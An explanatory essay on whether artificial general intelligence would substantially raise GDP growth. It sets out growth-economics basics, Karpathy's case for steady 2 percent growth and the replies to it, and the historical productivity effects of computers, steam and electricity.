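# Would artificial general intelligence raise GDP substantially? Karpathy's argument and the growth models against it

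## What GDP growth is and what a growth model says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that economic growth would stay at about 2 percent a year even with AGI, while Patel expected about 20 percent. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Moll and Imas (2026), lists predictions from AI insiders of 10 to 15 percent, 30 percent and 100 percent a year. The disagreement is partly about AI, but much of it depends on a few ideas from growth economics.

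### Output and productivity

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Glossary* defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the value of the final goods and services produced within the country. A loaf of bread is a final good, but the flour the baker used is not counted separately because the price of the loaf already covers it. Adding up household consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports gives the same total.

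Real GDP corrects this total for price changes. If every price doubles and nothing else changes, GDP doubles but real GDP stays the same. GDP per person divides real GDP by the population. It is a better guide to how rich people are, since a country's total GDP can also grow just because its population does. Whether a forecast means total or per-person growth matters a good deal when comparing forecasts of 2 and 3 percent, but makes little difference when comparing 2 and 20 percent.

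Output can grow because people work more hours, because they have more equipment, or because the same hours and equipment yield more. Economists attribute the third kind of growth to total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the measured inputs do not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Office of Productivity and Technology* that its statisticians calculate TFP growth by subtracting the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of costs, from the growth of output. The economist Robert Solow published this method in 1957.

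According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), the output of US private nonfarm businesses rose 2.6 percent in 2025, while capital input rose 2.7 percent and labour input 1.1 percent. With weights of 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour, the inputs together grew by about 1.7 percent. That leaves roughly 0.9 percent for TFP growth; the Bureau, using more exact figures, reports 0.8. TFP growth averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2025 and 0.6 percent from 2007 to 2019.

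The remainder, total factor productivity (TFP), includes technology, but also better management, economies of scale and the movement of workers and capital to more productive uses. When TFP is growing by 1 percent a year, reaching double-digit GDP growth requires either much faster TFP growth or inputs that grow much faster than workers and machines do now.

### The production function

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The most common one in growth economics is the Cobb-Douglas function:

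Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is real output. K is the stock of capital, including machines, buildings and software, and L is the amount of labour. A is TFP. It multiplies everything else, so a rise in A makes capital and labour more productive in the same proportion. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to capital.

The two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Increasing only one input raises output by much less. With α at 0.4 and the workforce unchanged, doubling the capital stock raises output by 32 percent, and ten times the capital multiplies output by only about 2.5, because there are too few workers to use the extra machines.

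α is also the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the reason takes one line of calculus. In the Cobb-Douglas function one more unit of capital adds αY/K to output. In a competitive market a unit of capital earns exactly what it adds. The economists Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give the intuition: if an input earns less than it adds, a rival firm will offer more for it, and if it earns more, its employer will let it go. There are K units of capital, so their owners receive K × αY/K, or αY. By the same reasoning workers receive (1−α)Y, which is the labour share, and nothing is left over. Economists cannot observe an exponent directly, but they can read this one off the national accounts.

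For the United States, the usual round numbers are 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour, but these are becoming outdated. Reuters, in *Fed's Barr* (2026), reported that the labour share held between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 53.0 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that starts in 1947. Inferring from this that α is now 0.47 would assume competition. Where firms earn monopoly profits, the income that does not go to workers overstates what capital contributes.

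The production function describes a single year. A growth model adds a rule for how the inputs change from one year to the next. In the simplest version, which also goes back to Solow, people save a constant fraction of output every year and turn it into new capital. If A and L stay fixed, each addition to K raises output by less than the one before, and growth fades towards zero. In this model, therefore, only rising productivity can keep income per person growing for ever.

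If A grows by 1 percent a year and α is 0.4, output per person eventually grows by 1/(1−0.4), or about 1.7 percent a year. One percentage point comes directly from productivity, and the other 0.7 comes from the capital that a richer economy can build. The total is close to the familiar 2 percent, which is a large part of the model's appeal.

However, the model does not require growth to stay near 2 percent. Trammell and Korinek stress that near-constant growth "is not a fact of nature" but a pattern in particular countries over the past two centuries or so. In the model, near-constant growth depends on A growing slowly and on a labour force that nobody can enlarge by investing. AI that does people's work could change both.

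### How easily capital replaces labour

The value of extra capital depends on how well it can substitute for labour, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers raise the ratio of the first to the second by σ percent.

σ between left and right shoes is zero, because nobody buys extra left shoes when only left shoes are on sale. Two filling stations on the same corner are close to the opposite extreme, since drivers will all go to the cheaper one. Most pairs of goods lie somewhere in between. When σ is below 1, the input that becomes abundant loses income share to the scarce one. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with food, which took a large part of people's income when it was scarce and takes a smaller part now that it is plentiful. When σ is above 1, the input that becomes abundant gains share. This is the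 case for factory-made and handmade goods, where factory-made goods took a growing share of spending as they became abundant. When σ is exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the shares do not change, which is why α is a constant there.

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows any value of σ:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

A and B now measure the efficiency of capital and of labour separately. The formula multiplies each input by its efficiency, raises both results to the power ρ, adds them, and raises the sum to the power 1/ρ. When ρ is 1, the formula is a plain sum, and a machine can replace a worker outright. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the inputs behave like left and right shoes, and the scarcer one limits output. At ρ = 0 the formula as written is undefined, but a weighted version approaches Cobb-Douglas as ρ nears zero.

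σ matters a great deal when capital becomes abundant. The following table shows the effect of multiplying capital while holding labour and efficiency constant, in an economy where capital and labour each initially earn half of income.

| σ | Output with 10 times the capital | Output with 100 times the capital | Labour share with 100 times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 99% |
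| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 times | 10 times | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | 9% |

With σ at 0.5, no amount of capital can more than double output, and nearly all income ends up going to workers because labour is scarce. With σ at 2, output keeps growing and workers' share of income shrinks, though their wages still rise in this example. Trammell and Korinek report that empirical estimates of σ for capital and labour are well below 1. Those estimates come from economies whose machines mostly needed people to run them, so they are weak evidence about machines that do not.

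### From levels to rates

People are bad at judging growth rates, so Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer the world will be by some date. If output multiplies by M over T years, the yearly growth rate is M^(1/T) − 1. Doubling output in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and increasing it tenfold takes 16.6 percent.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
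|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Each row is calculated as if the growth rate applied from the first year. If growth starts at 2 percent and climbs slowly, it must later rise well above 16.6 percent for GDP to grow tenfold by the same date.

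The last row is the usual threshold for "explosive growth". *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines this as real world output in a year exceeding 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its previous peak excludes recoveries from disasters. If a disaster cut world output by 40 percent and the world recovered within a year, output would grow by 67 percent in that year without passing its earlier peak. Some theorists reserve the term for growth whose rate rises without limit, so they would not count a steady 30 percent a year.

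A high growth rate need not last, so economists distinguish a level effect from a growth effect. A level effect raises output once. In the Solow model with α at 0.4, doubling a country's saving rate eventually makes output per person about 59 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth speeds up during the transition, then returns to its old rate. A growth effect permanently raises the yearly growth rate, so over a long enough period it adds more to output than a level effect does. An economy that grows at 3 percent a year instead of 2 will, after about 42 years, have gained more than it would have from a one-time rise of 50 percent.

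In the short run, a one-time rise in output and a lasting rise in its growth rate can look the same in the statistics. Suppose AI raises output by half and then has no further effect. If the rise takes ten years, it adds about 4 percentage points to growth each year. If it happens in one year, growth that year counts as explosive. One of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments for explosive growth is that fast enough automation would cause this kind of jump in output, so growth would surge, perhaps only for a while. A forecast of 30 percent growth in some year of the 2030s is therefore a much weaker claim than a forecast of 30 percent growth every year from then on.

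### What counts as AGI, and which question is at issue

Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do "any economically valuable task at human performance or better", a definition that dates from the early days of OpenAI. It includes physical work such as lifting boxes and fixing pipes. Karpathy complained to Patel that people now routinely leave out physical work, and called this "a pretty major concession". He guesses that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is work that someone could do from home. Trammell and Korinek leave out physical work and consider an AGI that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled human. Patel also set physical work aside and based the case for 20 percent growth on billions of human-like minds running on servers.

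AI that can do everything a person could do at a computer, but no physical work, is better described as Cognitive AGI. With Cognitive AGI, humans would still supply part of L, and whether that part holds back the whole economy depends on σ and on how soon the AI learns to build and run good robots. Erdil and Besiroglu write that standard models consistently predict explosive growth from AI that can effectively replace human labour in most or all economic tasks, so their conclusion does not automatically apply to Cognitive AGI.

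What AGI would do to GDP is a separate question from when AGI will exist and be in wide use. Erdil and Besiroglu disagree with Moll and Imas less than their headlines suggest. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is plausible once AI can replace workers broadly, but in their own interview with Patel they argued that AGI would take another three decades. Moll and Imas accept that textbook models can produce double-digit growth, and deny only that it will come in the next 10 to 15 years.

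Probabilities are easy to misread for the same reason. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even that widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth will both happen by the end of the century. Trammell and Korinek cite them as giving about 50 percent to a tenfold acceleration *if* AGI arrives this century, which is a different claim. If the chance that AGI arrives were 80 percent, an even chance of both would imply about a 63 percent chance of explosive growth given AGI.

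The speed of adoption is the one thing that connects the two questions. Suppose everyone agreed that AGI would eventually make the world ten times as rich. If firms and governments took 15 years to put it to use, growth would average 16.6 percent a year, compared with 4.7 percent if they took 50.

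## Karpathy's argument, step by step

Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later led the computer vision team behind Tesla's Autopilot. His case for 2 percent growth takes up about 25 minutes of the interview that Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Eva Roytburg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the interview "sent shockwaves through the tech world", and put this down to his sober view of the industry's progress towards AGI. The forecast for growth is a different claim. Karpathy never laid it out in order, but his answers fit together into five steps:

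1. AI is a continuation of computing, which is itself a continuation of centuries of automation.
2. Computers and mobile phones changed a great deal, but nobody can find them in the GDP curve.
3. This is because technologies arrive unfinished and spread slowly, so their effects average out into one exponential.
4. AI will also arrive with gaps. It will do some things and fail at others, and society will absorb it gradually.
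5. Growth will therefore stay in the same pattern, at about 2 percent a year.

Karpathy says he at first expected AI to raise GDP. He looked for its effect in the GDP figures and could not find it, nor could he find the effect of other technologies he considered transformative. His example is the iPhone, which people remember as a sudden break, although the first model had no App Store and lacked many of a modern phone's features.

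Even if the historical record supports Karpathy, growth may have stayed flat either because computers added little or because they added a lot while older sources of growth declined. Karpathy seems to hold the second view, since he agreed when Patel suggested that AI would keep growth at 2 percent just as the internet had. But AI would then have to add just enough growth to offset the decline in other sources, and Karpathy gives no reason why it would.

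Karpathy applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. Patel asked whether a million copies of Karpathy, running in parallel, would set off an intelligence explosion. Karpathy said yes, but added that one had been under way for a very long time, and compared it to a firecracker going off in slow motion. Engineers have always used their latest tools, from compilers to search engines, to build the next ones faster.

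He also expects the exponential to become "extremely vertical", which seems to conflict with 2 percent growth. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, accuses him of wanting both an explosion and an unchanged growth rate. The two are compatible up to a point. Anything that grows at a steady 2 percent doubles every 35 years, so on an ordinary chart half of the total rise falls in the last 35 years, and the right-hand end looks steep whenever the chart ends. However, a minute earlier Karpathy had also agreed that AI would continue a "hyper-exponential" trend, in which the growth rate itself rises. When Patel asked whether he meant a rising rate or a constant one, he chose the constant rate.

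### Radiologists, call centres and the size of digital work

Karpathy measures progress towards AGI by asking which tasks AI can already do as well as people. He thinks these are not yet a very large share of all tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once predicted that radiologists would lose their jobs to computer vision. Computers did become very good at reading the images, but the number of radiologists is growing. Karpathy says this is because reading images is only part of a messy job that also involves dealing with patients.

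Karpathy would look for automation first in call centres, where the work is repetitive and digital. A call lasts perhaps ten minutes and ends with a few changes to a database. Even there, he expects AI to take about 80 percent of the calls while people handle the rest and supervise teams of five AIs. He would also wait a year or two before drawing conclusions, because firms might have to rehire some of the people they let go.

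Patel suggests that a person who does the last 1 percent of a job could become very valuable, since the rest of the job depends on that person. Wages would then rise until AI had taken over 99 percent of the work, and collapse when it took the rest. Mowshowitz replies that wages will rise this way only if few people can do the remaining task. If anyone can do it, workers displaced by AI elsewhere will compete for it and keep the pay low.

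Karpathy guessed that 10 to 20 percent of the economy is pure knowledge work, which would limit what Cognitive AGI could do. He said he did not know the numbers, but that even this share would be worth a few trillion dollars in the United States alone. Mowshowitz puts the figure nearer 75 percent of economic value. He starts from a breakdown in which roughly a third of work is pure knowledge work and about 15 percent is purely manual. He counts half of the mixed remainder as knowledge work, which brings the total to about 60 percent of tasks. He then counts knowledge work double, because it is worth about twice as much, and gets 75 percent of value.

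The breakdown came from Sonnet, one of Anthropic's AI models, so it is hardly more reliable than Karpathy's guess. Karpathy counts only work that someone could do entirely from home, while Mowshowitz also includes the digital half of mixed jobs. Tasks are a better unit than jobs for estimating what AI could take over, and Karpathy himself said he prefers to think in tasks.

Suppose that labour is the only input and that every product needs digital and physical work in fixed proportions. Suppose also that AI does all the digital work for free, and that everyone who used to do it moves to physical work and is just as productive there. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1−s), where s is the share of work that was digital.

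With s at 15 percent, the middle of Karpathy's range, output rises by a one-time 18 percent. Spread over 20 years, that adds 0.8 percentage points a year to growth. With s at 60 percent, output rises to 2.5 times its original level, which adds about 4.7 points a year over the same period. A small digital share would therefore make Karpathy's forecast much easier to defend, but only for Cognitive AGI, not for AGI as he defines it.

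### What Patel replied

Patel thinks AGI differs from earlier technologies because it is labour itself. He said any startup founder would say the company needs more talented people. In his view, an AI that could fully replace a person would be like adding 10 billion people to the planet who invent things and start companies.

Karpathy answered that he was "pretty willing to be convinced one way or another", but countered that "computing is labor" too. People used to process information by hand, computers took over much of that work, the jobs disappeared, and growth carried on as before. He said the same of self-driving cars.

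This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines doing human work is new, but a weaker reply to Patel's point about quantity. When computers took over calculation, the people who had done it moved on to work computers could not do, and the number of people available for that work still limited output. An AGI in Karpathy's sense could do the remaining work too, and firms could get more AGI labor by building more computers.

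Self-driving cars are also too recent an example to show much, because they make too few trips for any eventual effect on GDP to have appeared yet. Mowshowitz estimates that Americans take about 100 million ride-hailing trips a week, and cites a forecast that the robotaxi company Waymo would reach 500,000 a week by the end of 2025, or half a percent of the market.

The two also disagreed about history. Karpathy said Patel was presupposing a "discrete jump" with no precedent. Patel pointed to the Industrial Revolution, which by his figures took growth from 0.2 percent a year to 2 percent. Karpathy was suspicious of the records from before that time but said he had no strong opinion. Patel's next point, probably his best, was that the Industrial Revolution was not a jump either. Growth became ten times as fast, even though someone looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would not find one crucial invention.

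If growth rose evenly from 2 to 20 percent over 50 years, it would go up by less than 0.4 percentage points a year, so no single year would look like a break from the trend. Karpathy may well be right that AI will arrive gradually, but we can't infer from this whether the growth rate will rise.

Patel's other example was Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which he said had decades of growth above 10 percent because they had many capable people and comparatively little capital. Patel acknowledged that they were catching up. They could copy methods and sell to existing markets elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do. Still, they are evidence that a society can reorganise itself at that speed, and Karpathy did not really answer the point.

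Patel also argued that AGI would need little help to spread. A smart, experienced immigrant finds a job or starts a company without anyone planning it, and Patel expects AGIs to do the same. People had to learn to use computers, so if AGIs could integrate themselves into the economy, the slow spread of computers would be a poor guide to how fast AGIs would spread. Karpathy replied that Patel was still presupposing a sudden jump. He had just said that he expected something that would do some tasks and fail at others, not a complete, fully flexible human "in a box".

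Toward the end, Karpathy restated Patel's view as an "overhang" of cognitive work to be done once a technology can do it, and Patel agreed. Patel added that population growth had driven economic growth for most of history, that populations in the leading countries had stopped growing, and that AGI would restart the process. Karpathy said he understood this view but did not "intuitively feel" it.

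Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the wider dispute may stem more from starting beliefs than from beliefs about AI, since the two camps stayed far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground. Karpathy is unusual among technologists because his starting belief is much closer to the economists'.

### Does the forecast assume AGI?

The interview mixes the question of how AGI would affect growth with the question of when AGI will exist and be in use. The table separates Karpathy's claims by question. The last column assumes AGI as he defines it, which includes the ability to do physical work.

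| Karpathy's claim | Question it answers | If AI could do every task |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a continuation of computing | What AGI would do | Needs a further argument, since computers never did every task |
| Computers and phones are invisible in GDP | What AGI would do, by analogy | Has the same weakness |
| Technologies spread slowly | How soon people use it | Can still hold, but delays the gains without making them smaller |
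| AI will arrive with gaps | How soon AGI exists | No longer true |
| Agents that can work like employees are about a decade away | How soon AGI exists | No longer matters |

The claim about gaps is the most problematic, because an AI that fails at some economically valuable tasks is not AGI by the definition Karpathy says he has always kept to. Mowshowitz mainly criticizes Karpathy for denying the premise of AGI in some places and accepting it in others without following through on what it implies. He accepts a gradual arrival, or even a ten-year wait, but disputes that ordinary growth would follow, because a slower transition "ends up in the same place".

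In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham names Karpathy among the smart people who seem to think AGI could exist without upending the world, and wonders to what extent they mean something else by the term. Cunningham means AI that can do every task any human can, with robots for the physical ones. He argues that if production still has a bottleneck that only people can clear, AGI has not yet arrived.

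Cunningham also gives a numerical example of slow adoption. He supposes that AGI doubles the economy's potential output every year, while actual output closes 3.5 percent of the gap each year. At that pace, halving the gap would take 20 years if potential output stayed fixed. But because potential output keeps doubling, the gap becomes so large that actual output would grow by 3.5 percent in the first year and by more than 50 percent in the fifth. This result depends on adoption speeding up as the gap widens. If firms could build and reorganise only so much each year, however much they stood to gain, the surge would be far smaller.

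Karpathy is better read as forecasting a path in which full AGI comes at the end of a long series of partial systems. By the time AI can do the last task, the economy has already absorbed the gains from all the others, so nothing dramatic happens in the year full AGI arrives. On this reading, the gaps in what the partial systems can do explain why the gains come gradually, so pointing to those gaps is not an evasion.

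Even if the gains arrive gradually, each year's gain has to be small. If AI adds no more than 1 percentage point a year to growth, a total gain of 20 percent takes at least 18 years, a doubling of output takes 70, and a tenfold rise takes about 230. Karpathy's argument therefore works only if the total effect is modest or the transition takes much longer than the decade he gave for getting agents to work, and he didn't argue for either.

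The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defends parts of Karpathy's view. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that treating AI as a normal technology is correct until some discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor. He thinks that even then, no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Karpathy goes further and calls recursive self-improvement itself "business as usual".

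That is a fair description of engineers with better tools. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and people still direct the work. A system that built its successor without people would be different, because the supply of engineers would no longer limit the pace of AI development. Karpathy gave no reason to think this difference is unimportant.

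Moll and Imas come closest to defending Karpathy's conclusion. They believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they do not expect double-digit growth soon. Their baseline is still 4 to 5 percent growth, at least twice his figure.

### Karpathy since the interview

Soon after the interview, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Karpathy described his timelines as five to ten times as pessimistic as those at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with the sceptics'. He then quickly changed his mind about how useful agents are. In October 2025 he told Patel that they "just don't work" as substitutes for an employee. By 26 December, according to Ifeng's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), he was writing that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In March 2026 he said on the podcast *No Priors* that he had more or less stopped writing code by hand.

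According to a summary on the blog Hoctroviet, he was cautiously optimistic about jobs in that conversation and cited Jevons' paradox, people's tendency to use more of something in total once it becomes cheaper. He expected cheaper software to raise demand for it, a point that bears more on employment than on GDP.

In May he joined Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he would help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. He expected the next few years to be "especially formative". He is now working on the kind of self-improvement he had told Patel was nothing new.

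His view that AI is uneven has held up better. In an April post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he wrote that OpenAI's free voice mode gets the silliest questions wrong, while the best coding model it sells can spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. He attributed the progress in coding partly to training. Developers can automatically reward a model when its code passes tests, but it is much harder to automatically reward it for a good essay.

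In October 2026 he sorted the world's population by experience with AI. InternetUA's *Лише п’ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026) gives his rough estimates. About 6 billion people have hardly used a language model, and 1 to 2 billion occasionally use a free one. About 20 million use the best available models professionally for programming, mathematics and other technical work. Only about 5,000 have access to the strongest systems inside the laboratories, where thousands of agents may work together for weeks on one project.

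These reported statements include no new growth figure and no retraction of the old one. They weaken the part of his case that relied on agents performing poorly, but they fit his claim that technologies spread slowly, since 20 million people are about a quarter of a percent of the world's population.

They fit less well with his picture of effects that average out. The iPhone improved while people were adopting it, but Karpathy now describes a technology that is improving faster than nearly all its potential users can keep up with. Ethan Mollick (2026) writes in *The Overhang* that models already on the market could transform large parts of the economy, but that human systems and processes are too slow to keep up. Patel's overhang was work that no machine could do yet, whereas Mollick's consists of machines that can already do the work, so the effect on growth depends on how fast people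 put them to use.

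## What past technologies did to growth

Karpathy claims that nobody can find computers in GDP, and his critics accept the fact he starts from, that US growth has stayed at around 2 percent a year for more than a century. The economist Matt Clancy notes this in *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with Besiroglu. Electricity, modern chemistry and the computer all arrived in that time, but Clancy says they are hardly visible on a chart of growth.

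Over shorter periods growth was much less steady. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) puts the average growth of US output per hour since 1889 at about 2¼ percent a year. But the rate was 1.6 percent from 1974 to 1995, 3.1 percent from 1995 to 2004, and 1.6 percent from 2004 to 2012. Computers were a major reason for the faster growth between 1995 and 2004.

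### Finding computers in the statistics

In July 1987 Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. Firms were spending heavily on computers, yet productivity was growing more slowly than it had in the 1950s and 1960s.

*A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) traces how opinion changed. In 1993 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that either the technology was less impressive than people thought or its effect was still to come, and he leaned towards the first explanation. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office expected output per hour to grow by 1.2 percent a year over the next decade, but four years later it expected 2.7 percent.

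The effect of computers on productivity was hard to see partly because early estimates were too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put productivity growth for 1996 at 0.8 percent, then raised the figure to 1.9 percent a year later and to 2.7 percent by 2007. Someone who looked for the effect of computers in the statistics in early 1997 would have found none, although productivity growth had already sped up. Karpathy could have missed an early effect of AI in the same way.

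Solow's own method for calculating TFP growth, known as growth accounting, is a better way to look. For output per hour, the formula is:

growth of output per hour = s₁ × growth of IT capital per hour + s₂ × growth of other capital per hour + s₃ × growth of labour quality + TFP growth

IT capital means computers, software and communications equipment. Labour quality rises when, for example, the workforce becomes better educated. Each s is the share of income that goes to that input, so an input with a small share cannot contribute much to growth unless it grows extremely fast.

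Computers added little to growth at first because they accounted for a small share of income. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, found that the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year in the early 1990s but earned only 1.4 percent of income. Multiplying the two gives about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year. They had already concluded in 1994 that this small contribution seemed paradoxical only because expectations were unrealistic.

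Computers also raised growth because the firms that made them and their chips became far more efficient. In the formula, this gain is part of TFP growth. Oliner and Sichel infer it from prices. If chips get much cheaper while chipmakers' wages and materials do not, chipmakers must be getting more out of the same inputs.

Growth in output per hour rose by about 1 percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel attribute almost half a point of this to firms using more IT and another quarter of a point to making computers more efficiently, which together account for about two-thirds of the increase. Jorgenson and colleagues attribute to IT almost 80 percent of the increase in productivity growth from 1973–95 to 1995–2000. Productivity grew even faster from 2000 to 2005, but IT explained only 24 percent of that period's gain over the 1973–95 rate.

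Byrne and colleagues later covered a longer period. The last row is what remains after subtracting the contribution of IT from the total.

| | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour (% a year) | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| From using and producing IT (points) | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| From everything else (points) | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.92 |

Over the whole 38 years, IT accounts for about 48 percent of the growth in output per hour, although the firms producing it always made up less than 7 percent of business output. Karpathy could not find computers in GDP because he looked at the total, which combines their contribution with everything else. Phones are harder to find anyway, because GDP leaves out much of what people get from them for free.

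The record after 2004 fits Karpathy's forecast better. Productivity growth fell back to its old rate even though IT reached nearly every office in the country, so the boom raised the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. After nine years of faster growth, output per hour was about 14 percent higher than it would have been at the earlier pace, and IT's increased contribution accounts for about half of that gain.

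Some economists thought even this gave computers too much credit. Robert Gordon argued that, after allowing for the business cycle, the whole speed-up had come from making computers and none from using them. Michael Kiley of the Federal Reserve estimated that computer hardware had reduced growth since the mid-1970s because installing it disrupted firms so much. Oliner and Sichel think Kiley exaggerates these costs, because his framework implies that most spending on training and upkeep should end with the investment boom, but old computer systems also need a lot of maintenance. Karl Whelan, another Federal Reserve economist, estimated that computer hardware added more than 0.8 percentage points a year to growth in the late 1990s. Because these estimates differ so much, the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern.

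### Steam and electricity

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. According to Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, steam did not catch up with water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, when steam engines were about 1.5 percent of the capital stock. Early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines needed better boilers, which textile mills could not get at a reasonable cost until the 1840s. In 1870, mining and cotton mills still used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services hardly used any. By the early 20th century, the best engines needed less than a fifth of the coal Watt's had used for the same power.

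Crafts measures the benefit of better steam engines by the money they saved. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Britain had about 9.7 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the saving came to about £38 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

Crafts then adds the growing number of engines and the railways. Even with these, in every period steam contributed less to British growth than the 0.68 points a year that IT contributed to American growth between 1974 and 1990. Perhaps a little under 0.2 points of the gap exists because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. The figures also leave out spillovers, such as the larger factories and industrial towns that better engines made possible. Crafts suspects these spillovers were important after 1850.

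By this estimate, the steam engine had its largest effect on productivity about 80 years after Watt's patent. The journal version, Crafts (2004), *Steam as a general purpose technology*, puts the gap at about a hundred years. For electricity, Crafts cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that the big boost to American growth came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. Manufacturers had to redesign factories built around steam engines. The IMF (2025) adds that each of these technologies started in a small part of the economy and produced its full benefits only after a broad reorganisation.

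These delays seem to be getting shorter, though their length depends on when one starts counting. Productivity picked up about 15 years after personal computers began to spread in the early 1980s, but large firms had computers long before anyone had a PC. Watt, too, was improving an older engine. The three cases show that a technology can be missing from the growth figures for decades and still matter later, so the absence of AI from GDP in 2025 was weak evidence about its eventual effect.

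Electricity may even have caused a visible break in the trend. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, cites the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that US TFP growth changed pace only once in 130 years, around 1930, after large-scale electrification. Philippon assumes that TFP normally rises by the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. If so, percentage growth drifts down as the economy gets richer, until a new technology makes the yearly increases larger. An obvious break in Philippon's series can therefore be invisible on a chart of percentage growth.

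### What a constant rate can hide

Growth accounting cannot show whether growth would have stayed at 2 percent without computers. Crafts points out that it measures how much of past growth came through a technology, not how much faster growth was because of it. Without computers, firms would have spent some of the money they spent on computers on other machines. They might also have invested less overall, because computers made other investments worthwhile.

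Clancy gives an example of how a technology could be essential to growth without raising the growth rate, based on a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose inventors must complete every task on a long list to produce 2 percent growth. Inventing gets harder, so each task takes 1 percent more hours every year. Machines also take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining ones. The extra people on each task make up for the extra hours, so growth stays at 2 percent.

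If automation stopped in this example, the growth rate would shrink by about 1 percent of itself every year, to about 1.2 percent after 50 years. If automation continued, growth would not rise, but automation would be responsible for two-fifths of it by then.

To tell such an economy apart from one in which new technologies hardly matter, economists need evidence of what growth would have been without them. Research effort is one kind of evidence, because keeping growth constant should take more and more research if older sources of growth are running out. FAI quotes an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth per person constant. This favours the view that new technologies have been making up for a decline elsewhere, though some of the extra research may have been wasteful.

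Economists can also compare similar firms, industries or countries that adopted a technology at different times. These comparisons can mislead because early adopters may be well-run firms that would have done better anyway. They also miss any benefit that early and late adopters share.

In the nine years after 1995, computers contributed more to growth, and growth from everything else also rose, from 0.79 to 1.56 points. If computers had only been filling a gap left by older technologies, growth from everything else should have fallen. So during that period, at least, computers added to growth instead of just maintaining it. Some of the gains elsewhere may also have come from computers, for example when firms reorganised around them.

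The older technologies probably kept growth from falling over the long run, but in Clancy's example growth stays constant only because tasks get harder as fast as machines take them over. Clancy accepts that growth would rise if automation became much faster or covered every task. Karpathy would have to show that AI will neither make automation much faster nor extend it to every task, and he cannot show that from the record of computers.

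### Growth before 1900

Two percent growth is fairly recent. Philippon, as quoted by FAI, finds that British GDP per person first began to grow between 1650 and 1700, and that its growth rate changed again around 1830.

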